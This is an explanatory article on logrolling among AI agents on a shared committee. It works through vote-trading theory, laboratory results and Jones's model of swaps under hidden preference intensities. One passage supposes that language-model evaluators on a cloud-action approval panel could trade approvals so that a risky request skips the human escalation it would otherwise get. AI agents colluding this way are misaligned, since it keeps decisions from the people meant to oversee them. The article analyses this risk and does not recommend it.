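# Logrolling between AI agents on a shared committee when preference intensities are hidden

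## What is logrolling, and how could a committee of AI agents do it?

Logrolling is the exchange of votes for other votes, not for money. One member of a committee backs a colleague on a decision the colleague cares about, and the colleague returns the support on another decision. Legislators do it routinely, and in 1908 the American political scientist Arthur Bentley called it "the most characteristic legislative process". Casella and Macé (2020) quote him at the start of their survey of the theory, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, and say they are surprised by how little anyone understands the practice. Economists and political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether it leaves a group better or worse off.

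AI agents could trade votes too. An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts or judges on behalf of a person or organisation (its principal). An AI committee is a group of these agents that uses a fixed rule to combine their votes into one decision, such as whether to pass a monitoring system's alert to a human or let new software go live. Agents that vote together on many such decisions are in much the same position as legislators. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that had AI agents trade votes without seeing how strongly the others cared and measured the whole committee's gain or loss. The evidence therefore has to come from theory, human voters and AI agents doing related things.

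### What majority rule leaves out

Under majority rule, each member has one vote per decision, however much the decision matters to them. A ballot records which side a member is on but not their preference intensity, which is how much they gain or lose from the decision. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, gives the standard case, in which two voters who care deeply lose to three who barely care. Asking voters how much they care does not fix this, Jones explains, because anyone who expects the answer to count has a reason to exaggerate on every issue.

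A trade is harder to fake because the trader has to give something up. A member who gives up a vote on one decision to gain a vote on another reveals only which of the two matters more to it, not how its priorities compare with those of other members.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic case for logrolling in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), whose chapter on majority rule is on Econlib as *Simple Majority Voting*. They argue that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter would both benefit if the opponent could offer something in return for the supporter's vote. They add that trading changes the result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority.

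Buchanan and Tullock's main example is a township of a hundred farmers. Four or five of them depend on each stretch of local road, and all hundred pay for every repair through a property tax. If the township votes on repairs one at a time, every repair fails, because about ninety-five farmers would be paying for a road they don't use. So the farmers make deals, each supporting repairs to other people's roads in return for support for his own, and the roads get repaired. But a farmer needs only 51 votes, so when he considers a deal, he counts the cost of the roads he has agreed to support and ignores what his own road costs the 49 farmers outside the deal. Everyone does the same with a different set of partners. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the township spends more on each road than even the farmers living along it would think sensible.

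Those 49 farmers bear what economists call an externality, which here means the effect of a trade on members who took no part in it. Externalities can also be good, as when a bystander who wanted the road mended gets it without trading a vote. Casella and Macé see no immediate reason why the good externalities should outweigh the bad, and most of the argument about logrolling is about whether they do.

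Group welfare here means the sum of all members' gains and losses, including those of members who did not trade. Jones uses the same definition. Much of the older literature used a weaker test, the Pareto test, which counts a change as an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. An outcome is Pareto inferior to another if it is worse for at least one member and better for none. The Pareto test has the advantage that nobody has to compare one member's gain with another's loss. But without that comparison, it cannot be used to judge whether a trade with both winners and losers is better or worse for the group, and most trades have both. The sum can be used to judge these trades, but only by assuming that everyone's intensities are on the same scale.

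### Three agents and two proposals

In this example, a committee of three AI agents, A, B and C, votes by simple majority on two proposals: E, to escalate an alert to a human, and D, to approve a deployment. A proposal that fails is worth 0 to every agent. The table shows what each agent gains or loses if a proposal passes, in two versions of the committee.

| | E, version 1 | D, version 1 | Both pass, version 1 | E, version 2 | D, version 2 | Both pass, version 2 |
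|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −2 | +7 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +9 | +7 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Group | +4 | +4 | +8 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Without a trade, both proposals fail by two votes to one in both versions, because only A wants E and only B wants D. If A agrees to vote for D in exchange for B's vote for E, both proposals pass by two votes to one. In version 1, A and B gain 7 each and C loses 6, so the group is 8 better off. In version 2, A and B gain only 1 each and C still loses 6, so the group is 4 worse off.

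(The zero for a failed proposal is a convention, and it does no work. Jones counts a failed proposal as a loss to its supporters and a gain to its opponents. That doubles every number in the two "both pass" columns and changes no sign.)

The deal works because A and B each trade a pivotal vote, meaning one that changes the outcome if it switches sides. E would pass if B switched its vote, and D would pass if A switched. A's vote for E is not pivotal before the trade, because E fails with or without it. Casella and Macé credit the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams with the general point that a swap can leave both voters strictly better off only if each gives up a pivotal vote. C's votes are pivotal on both proposals before the trade, but afterwards both proposals pass however C votes.

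Whether the trade is good for the group depends on how strongly A and B feel. Suppose each one's favourite proposal is worth x to it. Each trader then gains x − 2 and C loses 6, so the group's total changes by 2(x − 2) − 6, or 2x − 10. A and B want the deal whenever x is above 2, but the group benefits only when x is above 5. If x is between 2 and 5, as in version 2, two agents who reason correctly about their own interests will make a deal that harms the committee.

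The Pareto test gives the same result for both versions, because C loses in each. All three agents also vote the same way in version 1 as in version 2, before and after the trade, so a principal who reads the voting record can't tell the versions apart. The agents can't either if intensities are hidden, meaning that each member knows its own intensities and how intensities are distributed in general, but not those of its trading partner. A knows whether E is worth 9 or 3 to A, but not what D is worth to B or how much C will lose from the pair of proposals, so it can't compute the bottom row of the table. Jones models traders in this position and finds that their trades typically lower group welfare, though with exceptions.

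All of this assumes that the agents have private values, meaning that they want different things and each vote reflects what the agent wants. If they share a goal and differ only in what they know, a vote is evidence about the right answer, and an agent that trades its vote away withholds that evidence.

### Where AI agents vote, and where they might

Most of the published work on AI voters concerns designs or simulations. Much of it comes from blockchains, where online groups called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) run financial services and decide on changes by a vote of the people who hold their tokens. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an AI voter and ran it on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, the agent collects the text, the forum discussion, the course of the voting and the market's reaction. A language model then picks one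 option and writes a justification. The agent aims for the DAO's long-term growth and is instructed to assume that its vote could decide the outcome.

The agent's choice matched the real outcome in 92.5% of cases, against 76.6% for the average human voter. Many of these outcomes were easy to match, since the winning side held 99% of the voting power on the median proposal. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had 60% or less, Capponi and colleagues found that the agent matched the outcome 54.2% of the time. These close votes matter more for logrolling, because a single traded vote rarely overturns a landslide. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might well do better. But matching outcomes is little evidence of how an agent would trade votes in any case, because DAO-AI judged one proposal at a time, cast no live votes, and had nobody to bargain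 with.

A design much closer to the committee of A, B and C comes from He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*. Their problem is an AI agent that wants to do something risky to a company's cloud systems, such as shutting down a server. A panel of evaluators examines the request, and each one approves, rejects or abstains. The rule that combines their votes has three possible results:

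- Reject, if any evaluator with a veto rejects, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit.
- Approve, if no veto-holder rejects, rejections stay under the limit, and approvals reach the quorum.
- Escalate, in every other case.

Their prototype's panel has seven evaluators in five classes: two check policy, two check what else depends on the server, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects, and one connects to a human. A low-risk request needs three approvals from at least two classes. A high-risk request needs four from at least three, and for protected systems the dependency checkers and the human link also have a veto. He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 of them unsafe, and it blocked or escalated every unsafe one. They point out that this shows the software enforced the configured rules, but doesn't show whether those rules were good.

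As built, these evaluators cannot logroll, because they are small programs that run in isolation on the same file and keep no memory between requests. If a company replaced them with language-model agents that had different priorities and could talk to one another, one agent might drop its objection to a deployment in return for another agent's approval of a later one. Under this rule, one extra approval can turn an escalation into an approval, so a trade could keep a case from the human who would otherwise have seen it. An agent with a veto would have a lot of bargaining power, since it could block any request the others were ready to approve. These possibilities follow from the rule, but no one has reported them happening.

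There are few live cases of AI agents taking part in governance. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, surveyed projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, using figures up to 1 September 2026. Of the 855 projects they classified, only 10 described agents as taking part in governance, and even that count relies on the projects' own descriptions. They conclude that agents in governance "remain largely a blueprint". A draft technical standard for group decisions by AI agents, people or contracts, with ballots and appeals, appeared in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026), the draft is open for discussion and has not been adopted as a standard.

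The clearest deployed case involves one AI system among humans, so it has no other AI to trade votes with. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a board seat with voting rights to an AI system, SKAI, on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, and the board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI's contribution to its first meeting, a report on purchases from domestic producers, but mentions no vote that SKAI cast.

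GenLayer's documentation, *Optimistic Democracy*, describes a blockchain system that uses a panel of AI voters. Validators running different AI models judge a transaction independently, the majority decides, and anyone can appeal to a larger set of validators. GenLayer justifies this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them. Officially, the validators all share the same goal.

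### When a trade can arise

Members of a committee that meets once, on one question, have nothing to trade. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a referendum, where a voter can't offer support on the next issue because they don't know when there will be one. They expected logrolling wherever a fairly small number of people vote openly on a continuing series of measures. An AI committee that handles alerts and deployments all day fits that description if its members carry something over from one case to the next or face several cases at once.

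The members must also rank the decisions differently. A and B can deal because each gives up something worth 2 to get something worth more. If both had cared most about E, neither would have had a minor concession to offer. AI agents can exploit such differences. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example from a bargaining game in which two agents divide books, balls and a hat. The trained agent has no use for the hat and its partner has no use for the books, so there is an obvious swap. The game differs from a committee in that the two agents split everything between them, so no third member like C loses from their bargain.

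Finally, the agents need a way to make the deal and a way to see whether the other side kept it. Buchanan and Tullock note that a secret ballot prevents the agents from checking whether a deal was kept. Open voting may provide both, even if the agents never exchange a message about trading, because an agent can start returning favours. *NomicLaw* (2025), an experiment in which language-model agents propose rules and vote on them, measures this reciprocity by how often an agent votes for someone who supported it in the previous round. A high score wouldn't prove that anyone had struck a bargain, since two agents that agree with each other would also score high.

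## Does trading votes help when everyone's preferences are known?

Vote trading doesn't reliably help a group, even when every member can see what each decision is worth to everyone else. Fully informed members can trade their way to a result that all of them dislike. So having the agents on an AI committee publish their intensities, and finding a way to keep them honest, would not be enough to ensure that their trades help the group.

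### The two claims in *The Calculus of Consent*

In version 2 of the committee of A, B and C, A wants only to escalate the alert (E), B wants only to approve the deployment (D), and C wants neither. A and B would rather have both proposals pass than neither, B and C would rather have neither than E alone, and A and C would rather have E alone than both. These preferences form a majority cycle. Whatever the committee chooses, some majority would prefer something else, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an outcome that would beat every other outcome in a head-to-head majority vote.

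Casella and Macé find two precise claims in Buchanan and Tullock's book, both in passages by Tullock. Vote trading will reach the Condorcet winner if one exists, and will stop the committee from cycling between outcomes if none does. In *Theoretical Forerunners*, an appendix to the book, Tullock (1962) was answering the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had used majority cycles to prove that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Tullock objected that Arrow's voters always follow their preferences on each issue. Members who trade votes often vote against their preferences on one issue because they feel more strongly about another.

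But Tullock did not expect good results. In the same appendix he supposes that the hundred road-repairing farmers live in northern Michigan, where they vote on repairs in winter and do the work in summer. By spring each farmer faces a larger bill than he would freely choose. All of them would vote to do 1 per cent less on each road, but majority rule would never select that plan, because a majority would prefer to cut repairs on 49 farmers' roads by 2 per cent and leave the others alone.

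In the chapter on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock also concede that no coalition of 51 farmers is safe, since the 49 outsiders can win over two of its members by promising them very good roads. This looks a lot like the cycling that logrolling was supposed to end.

### Why trading cannot find a Condorcet winner

In 1967 R. E. Park replied to a defence of Buchanan and Tullock with a short argument. If an outcome goes against the majority on at least one proposal, that majority would prefer the outcome in which only that proposal is reversed, so the original outcome can't be a Condorcet winner. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the outcome in which each proposal goes the way its majority wants, which is what the committee gets if nobody trades.

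So trading can never produce a Condorcet winner that ordinary voting would have missed. When a Condorcet winner exists, trades can only leave it in place, replace it with another outcome, or replace it and later restore it.

Like most of the theory in this section, the argument assumes separable preferences, meaning that what a member gains from one proposal does not depend on what happens to the others. An AI agent that wants a deployment only if the committee doesn't escalate a related alert would violate that assumption.

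Park also argued that trades away from a Condorcet winner would not last, because the majority would reverse them. Casella and Macé point out that this depends on when members trade and whether anyone can enforce the deals, neither of which Park specified.

### Three good trades that leave everyone worse off

*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) gives the example that most weakened the optimistic view of vote trading. Three voters vote on six proposals, and the table shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

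| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 |
| Voter 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 |

Without trading, all six proposals pass by two votes to one, and each voter ends up with a payoff of 2. But voter 2 hates Y and mildly likes X, while voter 3 hates X and mildly likes Y. So voter 2 gives voter 3 its vote on X in exchange for voter 3's vote on Y. Both proposals now fail, and both voters are better off. The other two pairs of voters can make similar trades.

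| | Proposals that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | All six | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Voters 2 and 3 swap on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 swap on W and Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 swap on T and V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each swap raises each trader's payoff by 2 points and lowers the bystander's by 6. Each voter trades twice and stands by once, so each finishes 2 points below where it started, even though nobody was mistaken about anyone's preferences. The final outcome is therefore Pareto inferior to not trading, and no pair of voters can escape it by making a further deal.

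Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society but that systematic trading is dangerous. Their own example doesn't support the claim about occasional trading, at least if one adds up the gains and losses, because the first swap lowers the group's total from 6 to 4. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox also holds when decisions require unanimity, so a stricter voting rule doesn't guarantee protection either.

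As in the three-agent committee, both traders in each swap give up a pivotal vote, because any other vote would change no result and so be of no use to the other trader. This limits how well logrolling can register intensity. However much a member cares, it has no pivotal vote to trade if it is on the losing side of every proposal or if its side wins every one by a wide margin.

### Why trading stops, and where

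Each swap in Riker and Brams's example changes which votes are pivotal, so one trade can set up another. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) answers whether a committee could go on trading for ever by modelling trading as a step-by-step procedure. Votes work like paper ballots, each valid for one proposal, and traders hand them over, so there are no promises to break. Everyone starts with one ballot per proposal. Each step carries out a trade that would leave every trader strictly better off if the committee voted immediately. When no such trade is left, the distribution of ballots is stable.

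Trading between pairs always stops. The proof gives each voter a score, which is the number of ballots it holds on each proposal multiplied by its intensity on that proposal, all added up:

score of voter *i* = Σₖ (intensity of *i* on proposal *k*) × (ballots *i* holds on *k*)

A voter's score measures the ballots it holds, with more weight on proposals it cares more about, whether or not it wins with them. When two voters swap single pivotal ballots, each gives up one on a proposal it cares less about and gets one on a proposal it cares more about, so both scores rise and nobody else's changes. Since the number of ballots is fixed, scores have a ceiling, and trading must eventually stop. The argument needs an extra step for proposals with larger margins, because a voter may have to give up several ballots at once. A higher score doesn't guarantee a higher payoff. In Riker and Brams's example,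 every voter's score rises from 18 to 22 while its payoff falls from 2 to 0.

The guarantee fails if traders' deals include votes that don't change any result. Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and four proposals in which such deals return the committee to its starting point after four trades, so the cycle can repeat.

Trades among larger coalitions can also cycle. In another of their examples, seven voters face four proposals. Voters 1 to 4 each gain 2 from a different favourite and lose 1 from each of the other three, while voters 5 to 7 gain 1 from every proposal. All four proposals pass by four votes to three, which leaves voters 1 to 4 with −1 each. Those four can swap ballots so that every proposal fails and they each get 0. But then voters 1 and 2 can do better by swapping back, so that their two favourites pass. This leaves voters 3 and 4 with −2 each, so they swap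 back as well, and all four proposals pass again.

Even so, Casella and Palfrey prove that some sequence of trades leads to a stable distribution from any starting point. If every worthwhile trade always has some chance of happening, the committee will eventually reach one. This only partly supports Tullock's second claim, because the trading ends but the majority cycle remains. The committee of A, B and C stops trading once A holds two ballots on E and B holds two on D. A and C would still prefer to pass E alone, but they can't, because B holds the ballots they would need to defeat D.

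### Stable does not mean good for the group

Larger coalitions have one clear advantage. If the whole committee can trade together, it can't get stuck at a Pareto-inferior outcome, since everyone would join a deal to leave. Riker and Brams's voters, with 0 each, could hand all their ballots back and return to 2. (The first pair could then start trading again.)

But a Pareto-optimal outcome can still be bad for the group. Casella and Macé mention a different ending to the same example, in which voters 2 and 3 make a second swap, on W and V. Only Z and T then pass, giving voters 2 and 3 5 each and voter 1 −8. No coalition of any size can make a deal that all its members would want, so the outcome is stable and Pareto optimal. Yet the group's total is 2, compared with 6 if nobody had traded.

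Stability alone guarantees even less. If one member holds a majority of the votes on every proposal, the others have nothing to offer it, so a dictatorship is always stable.

Casella and Palfrey don't try to determine whether trading raises the sum of gains and losses. Their results depend only on how each member ranks the possible outcomes, and the sum can change while the rankings stay the same. In the three-agent committee, each agent has the same ranking in both versions. A, for example, ranks E alone first, then both proposals, then neither, then D alone. The procedure therefore leads to the same trade and the same stable result in both versions, but the trade adds 8 to the group's total in version 1 and subtracts 4 in version 2.

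Tullock's first claim holds less well than his second. With only three voters or only two proposals, trading ends at the Condorcet winner if there is one. With more of both, it may not, as Casella and Palfrey prove with an example of five voters and three proposals, here called P, Q and R.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | −7 | +1 | −1 | +4 | +1 |
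| Q | +1 | +1 | −4 | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| R | −3 | +4 | +2 | −2 | +2 | +3 |

All three proposals pass at first, and that outcome is the Condorcet winner. Voters 2 and 3 then trade votes on P and Q, so only R passes. Voters 4 and 5 trade votes on the same two proposals, so both pass again. Finally, voters 1 and 3 trade votes on Q and R, after which only P passes and trading stops. Three of the five voters prefer the original outcome, and the group's total has fallen from 5 to 1.

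The example also counts against the theorem in Koehler's *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that vote trading and majority cycles arise under the same conditions. Here the members trade even though there is a Condorcet winner, which by definition belongs to no cycle. They trade because they judge each deal by its immediate result and no outsider can cancel the deal.

### Looking ahead can make things worse

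Voter 2 started that sequence of trades and ended up worst off. Its payoff went from −2 to 4, back to −2, and then to −7. A more far-sighted voter might not have traded, so we might expect better results from traders who think ahead.

Casella and Palfrey (2018) tested that idea in theory in a July draft of *Trading Votes for Votes* and found the opposite. In their far-sighted model, a member joins a trade only if it prefers the outcome after the full sequence of trades to the outcome at the moment it trades, so it may accept a loss along the way.

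Far-sighted voters may be unable to reach a stable allocation of votes by trading. In a five-voter example, voters 1 and 3 can gain from a swap, but voters 2 and 4 would then make one that restores the original result. Short-sighted voters make both swaps and stop. Far-sighted voters can't follow that path, because voters 1 and 3 would end with the outcome they started from. Doing nothing isn't stable in this model either, since voters 1 and 3 still have a profitable swap available.

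If far-sighted members trade at all, they cannot end at a Condorcet winner. The first members to trade must prefer the final outcome to the untraded one, and by Park's argument the untraded outcome is the only possible Condorcet winner.

A series of trades can end with one voter deciding everything. In another five-voter example, both of two proposals pass, and short-sighted members find no deal worth making. Voter 4 wants only the second proposal, while voter 5 opposes both but minds the second less. Voter 4 gives voter 5 its ballot on the second proposal in exchange for voter 5's ballot on the first. The second proposal then fails, which temporarily hurts voter 4. It also hurts voter 3, who likes both proposals but prefers the second. Voters 3 and 5 then give all their ballots to voter 4, who becomes a dictator and passes only the second proposal. Voter 3 agrees because this is better than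 the result of the first trade, although it is worse than the original outcome. The group's total falls from 3 to 2.

Casella and Macé call this degree of foresight extremely demanding and improbable in practice, and they note that a different definition might give different results. AI agents that can search through long sequences of trades may come closer to it than people do, though this is a guess. Even if they do, this model gives no reason to expect the group to benefit.

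### What people did in the laboratory

In an experimental paper also called *Trading Votes for Votes* (2017), Casella and Palfrey had 85 university students trade votes in committees of five. One design had two proposals and two designs had three. Each student's screen showed what every proposal was worth to every member and how many votes each member held. Students posted offers to swap a vote on one proposal for a vote on another. When someone accepted, the student who made the offer saw what the result would be with that partner and could still refuse, which happened in just under a third of cases. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten more seconds after each deal. The computer then cast everyone's votes according to their preferences, and students earned money based on the result.

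The final distribution of votes was stable in 76% of rounds in the two-proposal design and in 64% in each of the other two, or just over two thirds overall. In more than 80% of rounds, it was at most one trade away from stability. On average, the students also gained votes wherever the theory predicted they would acquire them and lost votes wherever it predicted they would give them away.

The individual trades fit much less well. Only 17% to 26% left both traders strictly better off, depending on the design. Random trading would produce 1% to 3%, so the students were clearly looking for gains. But in every design, more than 40% of trades changed nobody's payoff because the votes traded were not pivotal. Casella and Palfrey couldn't rule out that these trades were mostly noise. They did find that students deliberately accumulated votes on the proposals they cared about most, even when this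 made no immediate difference, perhaps as insurance against other people's later trades. Full foresight was rare, since fewer than one trade in ten left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they made it. The version published in 2021 also has stronger evidence about where trading ends than about how it gets there.

The stability figures need careful interpretation because clumsy trading can also produce stability. A pointless trade can enlarge one side's majority so that no single vote on that proposal is pivotal, which blocks later deals. Still, the students came closer to stability than simulated random traders did.

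In all three designs, the most common result was the one the committee would have reached without trading, and results with higher total payoffs were more common than results with lower ones. This is not evidence that trading helped the group, because Casella and Palfrey had chosen preferences for which the total fell as trades changed more decisions. In the two-proposal design, the first swap that the theory predicts gives its two traders 37 and 20 extra points but lowers the committee's total by 38. The students did well as a group largely because so many of their trades changed no decisions.

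### Bundling

Members can also exchange support without swapping votes. They may return favours over time, or somebody may combine several proposals into one bill that passes or fails as a whole. In the committee of A, B and C, a bill combining E and D would pass with the support of A and B. Like the trade, it would help the group in version 1 and harm it in version 2.

Bundling adds an agenda setter, the person or program that decides what goes into each bill. Casella and Macé describe an example by Câmara and Eguia (2017) with three voters and three issues. Each voter gains 3 from one issue and loses 2 from each of the others. The agenda setter is not a voter, knows all the voters' preferences, and wants as many issues as possible to pass.

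If the committee votes on each issue separately, each loses two to one and the setter gets nothing. A single package of all three also fails, because everyone would gain 3 and lose 4. (If each favourite were worth more than 4, that package would pass and make everyone better off, so bundling can help.) A bill combining issues 1 and 2 passes because voters 1 and 2 each gain a net 1, though voter 3 loses 4.

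The setter can get even more by splitting each issue in half. Suppose the first bill contains half of issue 1 and half of issue 2, the second contains the other half of issue 1 and half of issue 3, and the third contains the remaining halves of issues 2 and 3. Each bill gives two voters half a point each and takes 2 points from the third, so each passes by two votes to one. Together the bills enact all three issues in full, a package that all three voters would have rejected in a single vote, because each voter gains half a point twice and loses 2 points once, for a net loss of 1 point.

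Câmara and Eguia worked out the setter's best agenda for a broad set of preferences. They found that it always leaves a majority of voters no better off than if they had voted on each issue separately, and often worse off. A program that sorts alerts and deployment requests into batches for an AI committee to vote on could have the same power, even if the agents never trade votes.

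## What happens when traders cannot see how strongly others care?

When two members swap votes without seeing each other's preferences, the group is usually worse off. A swap can help if most members barely care about most proposals while a few care a lot, or if a proposal's opponents care far more than its supporters. Both findings rest on a model Jones published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2025, although deriving the exact condition for the first takes further arithmetic.

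Traders in the previous section's models knew everyone's preferences, so they had no reason to trade a vote that wouldn't change a result. Jones's traders have to guess whether a swap will change a result.

### One swap between strangers

The committee has an odd number of members, n, and decides two proposals by simple majority. Each member has a value between −1 and +1 for each proposal. The sign shows whether the member favors or opposes the proposal, and the size is its preference intensity. A member gains its value if the proposal passes and loses the same amount if it fails, so reversing the result changes its payoff by twice its intensity.

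Members draw their values independently from the same probability distribution, which everyone knows, though a single member's two values may be correlated. Two members then have one chance to trade, with the first giving up its vote on proposal 2 for the second's vote on proposal 1. Neither knows how much the other cares, or even which side the other is on, and each assumes that nobody else will trade. Everyone then votes, and a member with an extra vote uses it for its own side.

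In an earlier draft, Jones illustrates the trader's problem with a committee of five. The trader values proposal 1 at +1 and proposal 2 at +0.5 and knows nothing about the other four. The extra vote on proposal 1 helps only if the partner opposes proposal 1, since otherwise the partner would have voted the same way. The other three members must also split two to one against, so that the partner's vote decides the result. In the same way, giving up the vote on proposal 2 hurts only if the partner opposes proposal 2 and the other three split two to one in favour. The trader's expected gain is therefore:

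2 × (intensity on proposal 1) × (chance that the vote it gets changes the result)
− 2 × (intensity on proposal 2) × (chance that the vote it gives up changes the result)

Suppose every member is equally likely to be for or against each proposal. The partner is then an opponent with probability 1/2, and the other three split the right way with probability 3/8, so both chances in the formula are 3/16. The trader's expected gain is 2 × 1 × 3/16 − 2 × 0.5 × 3/16, or about 0.19.

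### Give up the vote you care less about

The two chances in that example are equal, so they affect the size of the gain but not its sign. The trader gains whenever it gives up a vote on the proposal it cares less about and receives one on the proposal it cares more about. Jones calls making such trades the naive strategy.

The naive strategy is a Nash equilibrium if any pair of values is as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed. This means that no member can do better by departing from the strategy while the others follow it. For example, a member with +0.8 and −0.3 must be as likely as one with −0.8 and +0.3. A trader can then infer from a partner's willingness to give up a vote on proposal 1 that the partner cares less about that proposal, but not which side it is on, so the odds that the partner disagrees are still even.

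(There is always another equilibrium in which nobody offers a trade, because an offer is useless if no one will accept it. Jones sets it aside as uninteresting.)

Without that symmetry, each member compares the ratio of its two intensities with a cut-off that depends on the distribution. There are eight cut-offs, one for each combination of the member's two signs and the direction of the swap. Jones proves that at least one set of cut-offs exists at which trades occur and no trader wants to change its own. Some distributions have more than one such set, but Jones found only contrived examples and conjectures that reasonable distributions have just one.

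The cut-offs can produce odd behaviour. In one of Jones's examples, only 30% of members support proposal 1, while support for proposal 2 is evenly split. A member who values them at +0.8 and +0.4 gains from a swap in either direction, but one who values them at −0.9 and +0.4 gains from neither. This is mostly because their votes have different chances of changing the result. In a committee of 11, the first member's own vote on proposal 1 matters only if the nine members outside the swap split five to four in favour, which has a probability of about 7%. An extra vote matters if they split five to four against, which has a probability of about 17%. For proposal 2, both probabilities are about 25%. The first member therefore has little to lose by giving up its vote on proposal 1, even though it cares about that proposal twice as much. The second member opposes proposal 1, so the 7% applies to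 an extra vote and the 17% to its own, which makes its own vote worth keeping and means an extra one would rarely help.

### What the swap costs everyone else

Now take the symmetric case with 11 members, and suppose a swap changes the result on proposal 1. One trader wins and the other loses. The nine members outside the trade must have split five to four in favor of the original result, so five of them now lose and four gain. If intensities average m, the nine have a combined net loss of m, before doubling. The same is true of proposal 2.

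Each trader wins on the proposal it cares about more and loses on the one it cares about less. Call the difference between its two intensities its gap. Adding up the gains and losses and weighting them by their chances gives the expected effect of a swap on the whole committee:

group effect = (126/512) × (first trader's gap + second trader's gap − 2m)

The fraction, about 0.246, is the probability that nine voters, each equally likely to vote either way, split five to four in one particular direction. It changes with committee size but is always positive, so whether a swap helps or harms does not depend on committee size.

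The committee of A, B and C was a special case in which each trader's gap was x − 2 and C lost 3 on each proposal, giving 2(x − 2) − 6. When preferences are hidden, the expected loss of an average outsider replaces C's known loss.

In Jones's simplest example, every value between −1 and +1 is equally likely. The average intensity is then 1/2, and the average gap between two independent intensities is 1/3. The bracket comes to 1/3 + 1/3 − 1, or −1/3, so a swap lowers the group's total by 0.082 on average, which matches the figure Jones reports.

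Some swaps in this committee do help the group. If a trader knows only its own gap, the best estimate of its partner's is 1/3, so a swap benefits the group on average only if the trader's own gap is above 2/3. One trader in nine has a gap that large, but traders are willing to swap at any gap above zero.

### Which kind of ignorance does the damage

Most blind swaps have no effect. The table breaks down the average for the committee of 11 with uniform values. It counts only pairs with opposite priorities, since other pairs don't swap. The breakdown follows from Jones's model but is not in his paper.

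| What the swap changes | Probability | Two traders together | Nine outsiders together | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 76.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One result | 21.6% | +0.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| Both results | 1.5% | +1.33 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| Average over all swaps | | +0.164 | −0.246 | −0.082 |

Most of the harm comes from the middle case, in which only one result changes. One trader gets what it wanted, while the other gives something up and gets nothing back. If both traders were informed, the second would refuse the swap.

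If the two members could see how everyone planned to vote, they would swap only in the 1.5% of cases where both results change. The group's expected loss from such a meeting would then be 0.010 instead of 0.082, so hiding voting intentions makes the expected harm from a random pair about eight times as large. The difference might be smaller for a whole committee, because informed members could look for partners with whom a swap would change both results.

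Hiding intensities has no such effect on self-interested traders. Once the sides are visible, A can work out its own gain from its own intensities, and B's acceptance shows that B gains too. Learning how much B or C cares would not change A's decision. That information would matter only to a trader who wanted to avoid harming C, or to a principal deciding whether to allow the deal.

People may use information about how strongly others care when they have it. In *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, Charroin and Vanberg (2024) had people at Heidelberg University vote in groups of three on three projects, with everyone's payoffs on the screen and a chat box for making deals. Under majority rule, groups made about 45% of the available deals that raised the group's total payoff but only 22% of those that lowered it. The traders' own gains explained most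 of this difference in a regression that included both their gains and the group's. The rest may reflect restraint for the group's sake, which would be impossible if the payoffs were hidden.

### How unequal intensities need to be

The formula leads to a simple test, which is not in Jones's paper. When the distribution has the symmetry described above, the average swap helps the group only if the average gap exceeds the average intensity. If a member's intensities on the two proposals are also independent, the test becomes a condition on a familiar measure of inequality.

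The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it. It equals the average difference between two randomly chosen people's incomes, divided by twice the average income. With intensities in place of incomes, the average difference is the average gap, so:

Gini = (average gap) / (2 × average intensity)

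The average swap therefore helps only if the Gini coefficient of intensities is above 1/2. Jones describes three symmetric distributions in enough detail to check this.

| Distribution of intensities | Average intensity | Average gap | Gini | Group effect from the formula | Group effect in Jones's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.082 | −0.082 |
| Mostly weak | 1/3 | 4/15 | 0.40 | −0.033 | −0.033 |
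| Mostly strong | 2/3 | 4/15 | 0.20 | −0.197 | −0.197 |

The shares of helpful trades also match. Jones finds that about 24.5% of trades help when intensities are mostly weak and that none help when intensities are mostly strong.

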